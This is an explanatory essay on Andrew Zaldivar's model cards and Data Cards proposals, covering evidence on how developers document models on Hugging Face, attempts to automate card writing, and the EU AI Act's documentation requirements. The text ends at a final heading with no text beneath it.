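# Andrew Zaldivar's case for standardized AI documentation, and how it has fared

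## What Zaldivar and his co-authors proposed, and why

Andrew Zaldivar, a developer advocate at Google, co-wrote two proposals for documenting artificial intelligence: model cards (2019) and Data Cards (2022). Both concern machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behaviour from a collection of examples (the dataset) instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model card is a short structured document that a developer releases with a trained model, stating its intended uses, test results and limits. A Data Card is a structured summary of a dataset's origins, how it was made, its intended use and its known gaps. Zaldivar and his co-authors argued that such documents, in a common format and for defined readers, would help people outside the development team choose an AI system, question it and hold someone accountable for it. The European Union's AI Act has since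 made some AI documentation compulsory, and the developers of the most capable models publish long reports called system cards.

Zaldivar came to this work from Google's Trust and Safety group, where he used machine learning to automate the fight against abuse of the company's products. He holds a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to his Google Research profile page, *Andrew Zaldivar*, which lists only the two papers. He is third of nine authors on one and second of three on the other.

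Zaldivar's individual public record is thin and mostly concerns training for developers. In a post he signed alone, *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), he announced a self-study course in which students stop partway through an exercise to compare a model's performance across gender. He wrote that understanding the limits of one's own algorithms and data is a problem "far from solved". In 2019 he gave a technical demonstration for beginners, *Responsible AI practices*, and a conference talk, *AI transparency*, on reporting frameworks. He takes no position on the wider risks of AI in the posts or the talk abstracts.

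### Errors found too late

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, starts from a series of errors discovered in AI systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Researchers also found systematic errors in criminal justice tools and in software for detecting toxic comments. In these cases, the errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had complained. Any documentation that developers supplied contained little about performance or pitfalls, so buyers could not have known about the errors.

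Other industries had already faced this problem. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how their products perform under different test conditions. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender. Unlike that legal requirement, Mitchell and colleagues' proposal was voluntary.

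Their card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type, licence, contact | Spotting conflicts of interest; matching known bugs to the right version |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses out of scope | Ruling the model in or out quickly |
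| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments that may change performance | Seeing which differences the developer tested and which went untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty, and reasons for choosing them | Judging whether the measures fit the real cost of an error |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for using them, any processing | Repeating the test, where the data are public |
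| Training data | As much as the developer can disclose | Anticipating biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Seeing on whom the errors fall |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Following the developer's reasoning about harm |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice on use | Knowing what remains unknown |

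The best idea is in the factors section. A developer lists the factors likely to matter, then the factors actually tested, and must explain any difference between the two lists. Someone who never tested a face detector on different skin types therefore has to say so. Zaldivar and his co-authors are less demanding elsewhere. They don't ask for trade secrets, and when training data are confidential, they ask only for basic details of how groups are distributed in the data.

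### Breaking up the average

The core of the card is disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Suppose a face detector fails on 5% of 900 faces from one group and on 40% of 100 faces from another. That is 85 failures in 1,000 faces, so the developer can truthfully advertise an error rate of 8.5%. This average hides the fact that the error rate is eight times as high for the smaller group.

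The same thing can happen inside a group. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Hiring results would have looked acceptable when broken down by race or by gender alone, so they ask for results for combinations of groups as well.

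They filled in two cards to show the method. One covers a model that detects smiles, which they tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, breaking down the results by age and gender. The false discovery rate, meaning the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed a larger share of their real smiles. They concluded that the model might suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but might not suit a diverse audience. Under caveats, they noted that the card does not cover race or skin type because the dataset has no such labels, so their first demonstration could not test for the error that Buolamwini had made famous.

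The other card covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the API as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. It remains in service until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Mitchell and colleagues tested versions 1 and 5 of the classifier on artificial comments, made by inserting identity words into sentence templates. Version 1 did badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better.

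*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for version 1 and the later version 6, using the same measure as the card, pinned AUC. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. To calculate pinned AUC for a group of comments, such as those containing the word "gay", testers mix them with an equal number from the general pool. Between the two versions, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for comments containing "gay" and from 0.85 to 0.98 for those containing "homosexual".

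Their purpose, however, was to warn people against using the measure. They deleted half of the harmless comments containing "gay" from the test set, left the models unchanged, and recalculated. Version 1's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 only because the balance of toxic and harmless examples had changed. The 2019 card avoids this problem because its test set was balanced by design. Real comments are seldom balanced, so a developer who applied the card's metric to them could report less bias than the model has. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw co-wrote both papers, which came out within about two months of each other.

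Even a sound measure needs interpreting. Mitchell and colleagues remark that researchers often define fairness in terms that correspond to equal results across groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, many of them also at Google, show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that equal results are an unreliable guide to fairness when the data accurately reflect a society with real disparities. In another invented case, a medical model gives every patient the correct probability of falling ill. In one town each patient's risk is either 10% or 90%, and the best yes-or-no prediction is wrong 10% of the time. In the next town each patient's risk is either 40% or 60%, and the best prediction anyone could make from the same information is wrong 40% of the time. Retraining could close that gap only by making predictions worse for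 the first town. Pfohl and colleagues would keep the breakdown by group and add explicit assumptions about why the groups' data differ. Without those assumptions, readers can't tell whether a model is fair from whether its card shows a gap.

### From a form to accountability

The larger argument is that cards change what people do, and here the 2019 paper has much less behind it.

The first argument for standardized documentation is that customers can compare two models side by side if every developer fills in the same sections. Mitchell and colleagues did not try this with rival models. Comparison also requires the same test data, groups and measures, and the authors concede that datasets suitable for disaggregated evaluation "are not yet common". They let developers tailor the sections to the model and the reader, which is sensible but makes comparison harder.

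Comparing models is then supposed to help people choose between them. Zaldivar and his co-authors list seven kinds of reader, from machine learning practitioners to policymakers to people whom a model affects, and suggest how each might use a card. They do not test cards with any of these readers, and leave the study of how readers interpret and use them to future work. Doshi and Zaldivar (2020), in *Responsible AI with TensorFlow*, a guide for users of Google's machine learning software, are equally cautious, writing that cards "could" help developers, policymakers and users understand a model, so that people are less likely to use it in unsuitable contexts.

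Informed customers should in turn reward disclosure. The paper says developers "may be additionally incentivized" to provide details because potential users will be better informed. That may be right, but a developer whose model does badly on some group has a reason to keep quiet unless silence looks suspicious, which happens only once most competitors publish cards. The incentive therefore works best when the practice is already common. The work of making a card also weighs against the incentive. Fang and Miao (2020), in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, wrote that Google's cards took "substantial time and effort". Their software fills in performance statistics automatically but leaves intended uses, limits and ethical questions to a person.

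Finally, Zaldivar and his co-authors suggest that people harmed by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies". A published 40% error rate for someone's own group, for example, would help support a complaint. But they do not say who would receive the complaint or what would oblige that body to act, so this is the least developed part of their argument.

The paper does show that there were hidden errors and that breaking down the results exposes them. It doesn't establish that a card would have exposed them in time. The toxicity classifier is an awkward example, because users noticed the problem in version 1 and Jigsaw's team had fixed much of it before the card existed. Mitchell and colleagues write that with cards as a standard part of launches, such teams "may be able to find and mitigate some of these biases earlier". They present this as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one.

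### Writing for a particular reader

In *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson took up the neglected question of who reads these documents. Mahima Pushkarna, a designer at Google, told an interviewer that she, Zaldivar and their colleague Tulsee Doshi had seen "a huge gap" in the documentation of human decisions about data. In Klimenko's *Mahima Pushkarna is making data easier to understand* (2022), she gives the example that a model trained on data with two or three age brackets will turn out very differently from one trained on data with ten. The dataset doesn't record why someone chose those brackets.

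The team spent two years on the design. Participants across their studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque because they were dense, technical and written for people who already knew the subject. In a three-day exercise, thirty experts at Google could not name an exemplary piece of documentation but easily named terrible ones. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore define transparency as "a clear, easily understandable, and plain language explanation" of what a thing is, what it does and why.

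They sort the people around a dataset into producers, agents and users. Producers make the dataset and its documentation. Agents (people here, not AI agents) read the documentation and have the power to decide whether or how anyone uses the data. In a working draft, Pushkarna and colleagues count policy experts, investigative journalists and community representatives as agents, though they may never open the dataset. Users use the resulting products and sometimes supply data in doing so.

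Data Cards are for agents. The authors argue that users need quite different explanations, along with controls, inside the product, and should get a separate document designed for them. This is a more realistic view of readership than the 2019 list. It also complicates the hope of redress, at least for datasets, because someone harmed by a product would now depend on a journalist, a lawyer or a reviewer to read the card and act on it.

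Agents vary too, so a Data Card has questions at three levels of detail. Zaldivar and his co-authors use sensitive human attributes, such as race, religion or disability, as an example.

- Telescopes are broad questions that apply to any dataset. Does it contain sensitive human attributes? Tick which ones.
- Periscopes cover the particular dataset. For each attribute, did the team collect it on purpose, or could someone infer it from the rest of the data?
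- Microscopes cover the reasoning. Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use?

A team documenting a collection of recorded phone calls, for example, would first tick boxes for age and geography. It would then explain that it asked callers their age, but that a listener could guess their region from their accents. Finally, it would write that it wanted ages because an earlier speech recognizer had failed older callers, and that nobody should use the recordings to profile people by region. Ticking the boxes takes a minute and mainly helps people search a large archive. The last answer is the one that might stop a misuse. It is also the hardest to write, as Pushkarna and colleagues found with microscopes generally, because the team has to put into words what it knows but has never had to say.

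Some subjects, such as consent, come up throughout a dataset's life. For these, Zaldivar and his co-authors offer a grid called OFTEn, whose rows are origins, factuals (the countable properties of the data), transformations, experience in use, and a single worked example. At each stage the team asks who, what, when, where and why. For consent, it might ask who set the terms and when they expire.

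Reviewers then rate the finished card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five dimensions, giving evidence and a suggested improvement for each rating. Accountability is whether the producers show ownership, reflection and systematic decisions. Utility is whether readers can tell if the data suit their task. Quality covers the rigour and completeness of the dataset and how accessibly the card conveys them. Impact covers the good and bad consequences a reader should expect. The fifth dimension, risk and recommendations, covers known dangers and ways to avoid them. Because reviewers judge accountability by what the card says, a team can earn "outstanding" for explaining its decisions well even if no one outside the team has the power to overrule them.

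Zaldivar and his co-authors describe their evidence, which comes from two case studies of Google teams, as "qualitative and anecdotal". They say that measuring the true value of Data Cards will have to wait for wider adoption. They also disclose that Google funded the work and that its legal department helped review and approve the manuscript.

*The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) is a free toolkit of 33 group activities for applying the method. Teams work through four modules (Ask, Inspect, Answer and Audit), starting by agreeing on what transparency means and ending by checking finished cards before publication.

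### What the authors did not promise

Zaldivar and his co-authors were fairly modest about what documents can do. Doshi and Zaldivar wrote in 2020 that responsible AI also needs policy changes, rigorous review and diverse decision-makers. Pushkarna and Zaldivar call the Playbook "not a comprehensive solution" for fairness, accountability or transparency. The Data Cards paper warns about transparency standards that turn into checklists, which people can fill in without the thought or testing they were meant to prompt.

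Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to follow, not replace, a careful review that had already found the model's foreseeable benefits greater than its risks. They write that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, deliberate or accidental. That doubt is in tension with their argument for a standard format, so they proposed using cards alongside third-party audits, attempts by technical and non-technical people to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

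## What developers write: Google's teams and Hugging Face

Zaldivar and his co-authors collected some of the best evidence against their own proposal. While designing Data Cards, they helped 12 teams at Google write 22 of them and studied how more than 18 producers worked. Pushkarna and colleagues report that producers tended to ignore the blank template and instead edit a copy of a finished card for a similar dataset, so wrong answers carried over to the new card. Producers also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, some of which turned out to matter, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer.

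Writing "N/A" is probably the most damaging of these habits, because a team can write it when it doesn't know, has nothing to report or has something to hide. Readers in the same research said known unknowns mattered to them as much as known facts, and they wanted to be able to tell whether missing information was unknown or withheld.

Two case studies went better. The dataset in one had 100,000 boxes around people in 30,000 photographs, and a research team had labelled each person's apparent gender and age range. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Google's internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, so they asked how annotators had decided. That share turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of data, and 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the picture, which made age hard to judge. The team kept the labels and added a section on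 box sizes so that readers could see why so many ages were unknown.

The other team had noticed that some models were guessing people's gender from their names, and that earlier training data contained too few names from outside America. It built a more geographically varied set of Wikipedia biographies. Writing the card took about 20 hours and made the team reconsider how it had chosen the data, which delayed the project. Colleagues who discussed the card pointed out that gender is hard to establish from a biography. The team decided to define perceived gender by the gendered words in the text, and explained why the dataset left out non-binary people. It said these comments would have been more useful at the design stage.

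Both teams had a designer's help, so conditions were favourable. Much of the benefit for both teams came from other people's questions, and the card gave those people something specific to ask about. Google has reviewers who can ask a team such questions before release, but a public website usually has no such reviewers.

### Hugging Face in 2022

Model cards became common through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish or download models. Each model comes with a README, the text file that usually introduces a piece of software. The site displays this file under the label "Model Card", even if it contains only a few lines of installation instructions. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, point out that Hugging Face offers guidance and training on writing cards but does not check what the file contains.

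They audited 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the 2019 template. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as READMEs that didn't mention model cards on the code-sharing site GitHub, so calling a file a model card had apparently made very little difference. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, were more complete. Only 32% of all the documents described uses to avoid, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support what they said about ethics.

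*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) has the largest count, based on data from October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Of 74,970 repositories, each holding one model's files, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, although the paper's text also gives 44.2%. Models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. A program searched each card for keywords to see which sections the developer had filled in.

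| Section | Share of the 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most-downloaded models | Share of all 74,970 repositories (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | 31.8% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | 7.5% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | 6.6% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | 0.9% |

About one in thirteen repositories therefore had a limitations section. Developers described how they had built the model far more often than where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give one average for the whole test set instead of the separate figures that disaggregated evaluation calls for. The gap was also widening, because fill rates for the training and environmental impact sections were rising while those for the other sections were falling.

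Liang and colleagues ran an experiment, which is rare in this field, to test whether detailed model cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone. For 16 models whose cards were added in mid-November 2022, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. For the 26 models whose cards were added a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models.

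Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect among those 26. That explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. Because the samples are small, the results suggest only that a card may attract users.

Downloads don't measure accountability. A card is partly meant to tell people when a model doesn't suit their purpose, so an honest limitations section should sometimes reduce downloads. A download count also doesn't show whether anyone read the card, or whether the people the model was later used on had any way to object. The experiment tested whether cards help promote models, and they may well do so.

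### Popular models in 2026

Almost all popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. It found cards for 99.6% of them and safety-specific fields in 75.2%.

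These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022, so they do not show that the gaps have closed. The earlier study covered every repository on the site, including thousands that hardly anyone used, while this one covers only the most popular. The measures also differ. Chae and colleagues searched for safety keywords drawn from a US government list of AI risks, so a passing mention of a risk could count. Developers mentioned harmful bias, the problem that prompted the 2019 paper, for 183 of the 500 models. The safety statements were often vague disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not explain how anyone had tested for it or what had gone wrong.

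They also found that a model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords its documentation contained. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models fewer. These findings are compatible with the 2022 figures, in which the top 100 models had much fuller cards than the rest, because Liang and colleagues compared the top models with the whole site, while Chae and colleagues looked only at top models. Bhat and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the 100 most popular models and the next 270. It seems that very obscure models have poor cards, and that above a certain level of popularity, quality depends on the developer's habits.

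Nearly all popular models now have cards, but developers who disclose more do not get noticeably more downloads. This casts doubt on the hope that informed customers would reward disclosure, because that incentive should work best when nearly every competitor publishes a card.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from AI guidelines, documentation frameworks, earlier studies and cards. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending in early 2025. The praised cards together met 13 of the requirements, and the trending ones met 11. None of the ten addressed how a model's decisions could be explained or covered user autonomy, which includes whether a person can override the model. They also included almost nothing on how developers had looked for bias.

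This is partly the template's fault. The 2019 card didn't cover explanations or overrides, so a developer could complete every section and still fail those requirements. It did cover fairness, so developers have less excuse for falling short there.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, of which 993 had cards. Only 231 of the 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description. After removing near-duplicates and adapted versions of other models, they had 48 long, detailed cards. They sorted the contents into the sections of the 2019 template and checked them by hand.

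These 48 model cards are about the best on the site. Developers named factors likely to affect performance in 33 of them, but named the factors they actually tested in only 21. They gave results for combinations of groups, such as older men or darker-skinned women, in just four. Developers have mostly not adopted the reporting of results by group, which was the new part of the model card in 2019.

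### Box-ticking and the replies to it

All this invites the charge of box-ticking, a danger the Data Cards paper itself saw in checklists. A template shows developers what a responsible document looks like, which makes it easy to produce one without doing anything responsible. They can fill the limitations section with a stock sentence instead of the results of a month of testing, and nobody on Hugging Face checks the difference. In 2022, 89.2% of the limitations sections for the top 100 models contained a disclaimer. Bhat and colleagues report that one company's entire discussion of ethics was that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". If readers find such a sentence reassuring where a blank would have been a warning, a hollow card is worse than none. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may regard cards as little more than marketing.

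The critics are right about the incentives, but they have not shown that the template itself makes documents uninformative. In Bhat and colleagues' audit, developers who had never heard of the template, or had ignored it, almost never discussed ethics. Most of those who chose to use it did discuss ethics, though often weakly, and they may simply have been more conscientious. The template can also hold information that would be useful to, for example, a buyer planning to install cameras in a dark car park. In its card for a model that detects people in images, Nvidia warned that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on people more than 20% hidden, and in poor light.

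One reply to the critics is to put the questions to developers while they are still building the model. Bhat and colleagues wrote a tool called DocML, which opens a panel beside a data scientist's coding notebook. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before export. In a test, eight people used the tool and eight worked without it. All sixteen had to choose a model, develop another and update a deficient card.

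Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the fact that their model used race and ethnicity, while nobody in the other group did. This is only weak evidence that the tool helped. If three of the sixteen would have written about ethics regardless of the tool, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. The tool did not make people more accurate. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the code, and the eight people with DocML corrected nine in total, compared with ten for the others. Bhat and colleagues concede that a laboratory is a poor place to test nudging, since they had just told everyone about model cards. It is unknown whether the effect would last for months under a deadline.

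Even an imperfect document may change what its readers notice. Boyd (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* with a datasheet, a question-and-answer document about a dataset that is similar to a Data Card but longer. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a dubious assignment in which a jewellery chain wanted face recognition to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious" behaviour. The training photographs showed mostly white people and mostly men. Boyd gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet that disclosed this imbalance, and asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes.

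Seven of the 11 people given a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who weren't given one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. One of the 11 never opened the datasheet and named no ethical problem even when Boyd asked directly.

The engineers' comments are more informative than the count. One joked through most of the datasheet, dismissing section after section as irrelevant, until reaching the question of whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people pictured, which was answered "no". "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. The plain "no" worked much better than the "N/A" that someone filling in the datasheet as a formality would have written. But another engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that people had already aired some of the concerns,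 which is the reaction critics fear. That engineer went on to read it sceptically, though a busier one might have stopped.

Boyd measured whether engineers noticed problems with the data. They made few decisions in the time they had, so the experiment can't show whether they would have refused the data, collected better photographs or carried on regardless. Documentation can protect people only if it changes such decisions.

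### Letting a machine write the card

The remaining reply is to automate the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaGAI* that community platforms such as Hugging Face now host more than two million models and datasets, many from people without the time to document them properly. Automation has already had modest success. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, 542 appear to have been written automatically by model-building software, and few developers would have calculated their carbon emissions by hand.

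Language models can now draft a whole model card. Toma and colleagues had one write cards for their 48 models from the repository files and any related research papers, then used other AI models to check each section against those sources. By this check, 26 of the 48 cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one faulty section. Most faults were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were plausible details made up to fill a gap. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes.

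The more serious weakness is in the source material. Generated text matched the developers' own least closely in the recommendations, the caveats and the reasons for choosing particular data. The developers left the caveats blank in three of the 48 cards, and the language model left them blank in 12 because it lacked information. A blank is better than an invented caveat, but caveats are a large part of what a card is for. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built a test of automatic card writing from 2,541 sets of documents. Systems that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the source. When the researchers had three language models draft the same cards, the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little about ethics.

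Pushkarna and colleagues had already found that readers of Data Cards strongly opposed this kind of automation in fields that contain assumptions or reasons. People were happy for software to produce charts, tables and statistics, and Google's producers often asked for it. The readers were right to object, and more capable models won't change that. If a team never recorded why it left a group out of its tests, a language model can only leave the field blank or guess. A good guess is more dangerous than a blank because readers can mistake it for the team's explanation.

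A sensible arrangement would have software fill in whatever it can count and developers explain the reasons for their choices. Toma and colleagues did not test whether developers who no longer had to write the routine sections would write better caveats or simply publish the software-generated draft.

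## Documentation required by law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, gives public authorities the power to require documentation for some AI products and check that it is true, which nobody on Hugging Face can do with model cards. Under the Act, providers, the companies that develop AI and put it on the market, must keep technical documentation and give it to authorities on request. The rules differ between high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive purposes, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

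### The debt to model cards

The Act mentions model cards only in its preamble. In *Recital 89*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lawmakers encourage people who give away open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". The data sheets are the question-and-answer documents about datasets that Boyd tested on engineers. Lawmakers did not mention Data Cards. Their encouragement is not binding, because recitals explain an EU law without creating obligations.

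So lawmakers knew of model cards and thought them common enough to recommend. There is less evidence that they based the binding rules on them. *Annex IV*, which lists what the documentation for high-risk systems must contain, includes "datasheets" on training data, and much of the rest resembles the 2019 card. But electronics makers published datasheets long before machine learning had them, and EU product-safety law already required manufacturers of goods such as machinery to keep technical files. Lawmakers could have drawn a similar list from either tradition.

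In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) adapted model cards and Data Cards to a draft of the Act, and added one card for the planned use and another for the system in operation. Their work suggests that cards can hold much of what the law requires, but it isn't evidence that lawmakers based the requirements on cards.

### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to what Zaldivar and his co-authors proposed. Under Article 11, a provider must write the documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation's readers are national authorities and notified bodies, independent organisations that certify regulated products.

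Annex IV covers the system's intended purpose, where the training data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and why the performance measures suit the system. It also covers foreseeable risks of discrimination and the system's accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". This makes disaggregated evaluation, which developers on Hugging Face have mostly not adopted, a legal duty. Mitchell and colleagues had conceded that a model card depends on its creator's integrity. Under Annex IV, the people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which at least identifies who they are.

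The list omits combinations of groups. A company selling recruitment software could report its accuracy for women and for Black applicants without testing it on Black women, the gap that the General Motors case exposed.

Article 13 entitles organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, to a shorter document, the instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and the risks of foreseeable misuse. They must give performance by group only "when appropriate", which the article doesn't define. An employer could therefore buy the recruitment software without learning that it works badly for older applicants, even though the provider has the figures on file.

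The public can see even less of the documentation. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to enter the instructions for most stand-alone high-risk systems in a public database, with exceptions for policing and migration. A rejected applicant could look up a system's instructions there, but not its test reports.

### General-purpose models

*Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must:

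- keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Only the summary has to be public.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. It also doesn't cover the copyright policy or the training summary because, as lawmakers explain in Recital 104, releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data. The Act therefore doesn't require a model card for an ordinary open-source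 general-purpose model, and Recital 89 doesn't recommend one either.

The Act's rules on evaluation results are weaker in its annexes than in Article 53. Article 53 requires a model's technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", and it requires that companies building on the model be able to understand its capabilities and limitations. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex XI, which sets the minimum contents for authorities, evaluation results appear only among the extra items for models with systemic risk. Annex XII, the equivalent list for business customers, includes neither evaluation results nor limitations.

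An earlier draft of the Act was stricter. It would have required developers of foundation models, a term that overlaps with general-purpose models, to test them on standard benchmarks and report the results of internal and external tests. These requirements appear in a list that Rishi Bommasani and others extracted from the draft in 2023 and that Brajovic and colleagues reproduce. Bommasani later became vice-chair of the group that wrote the rules' practical guide to transparency.

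### The Model Documentation Form

That guide is one chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which is the closest thing in EU practice to an official model card.

The form covers the model's identity and design, its distribution and licences, its uses, how the provider trained it, the data, and the computation and energy consumed. Each item has three boxes beside it, which show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems). The AI Office can learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range, such as 50 to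 100 billion. Downstream providers learn what type of data the provider used, its broad sources (web crawling or user data, for example) and how the provider cleaned it. Only authorities can learn how the provider selected the data, what it did about biases in the data, and why it made its main design choices. Only downstream providers receive the software requirements.

| Subject | Model card (2019) | General-purpose models: the form | High-risk systems: the Act |
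|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Either intended uses or restricted ones, in about 200 words; authorities and customers | Intended purpose, for authorities and deployers; risks from foreseeable misuse, for deployers |
| Training data | As much as the developer can disclose | Detailed; customers see only part | Origins, selection, labelling and cleaning, for authorities; some details for deployers "when appropriate" |
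| Evaluation | Test data, measures, reasons and results | Describes the test data; no field for results | Measures, test logs and signed reports, for authorities; expected accuracy for deployers |
| Results by group | Each group, and combinations of groups | No field | Accuracy for specific groups, for authorities; for deployers "when appropriate" |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken | No field; the nearest items are checks for unsuitable or biased data | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |

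The form is strongest on training data, where the 2019 card was least demanding, and has nothing on results by group, which were the card's main purpose. This is partly because a general-purpose model has no single task. The developer of a smile detector knows what counts as an error and can count errors by age and gender, but the developer of a chatbot model can't do that for every use its customers will find. Customers therefore have to do some of the testing. A company that builds recruitment software on the model, for example, must report accuracy by group for its own product. It would still benefit from knowing which groups the developer had already tested. It can ask, and signatories to the code commit to answering reasonable requests within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, but the form doesn't prompt developers to record the answer beforehand.

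The form improves in one small way on the unexplained "N/A" that Google's teams used. A provider that can't estimate its energy use because a supplier withheld data may enter "N/A", but should then state what kind of information is missing, so readers can tell why the figure is unknown. Unfortunately, the form has no equivalent instruction for the model's failures.

### Sorting by reader

The form's tick boxes sort information by reader, as the Data Cards paper urged, and more strictly than a data card does. The paper's intended readers for data cards included journalists and community representatives, but the form has no column for them. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing what they have documented.

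Even authorities receive the documents only on request. Under the code, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets.

A decent argument for this secrecy is that a company may tell a regulator things it would never publish, and Mitchell and colleagues had not asked for trade secrets either. The Act also supplies something their account of redress lacked, a national authority with power to act on complaints from anyone who suspects an infringement. But the person complaining usually can't see the evidence and must hope that the authority asks for the right document.

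### What applies in December 2026

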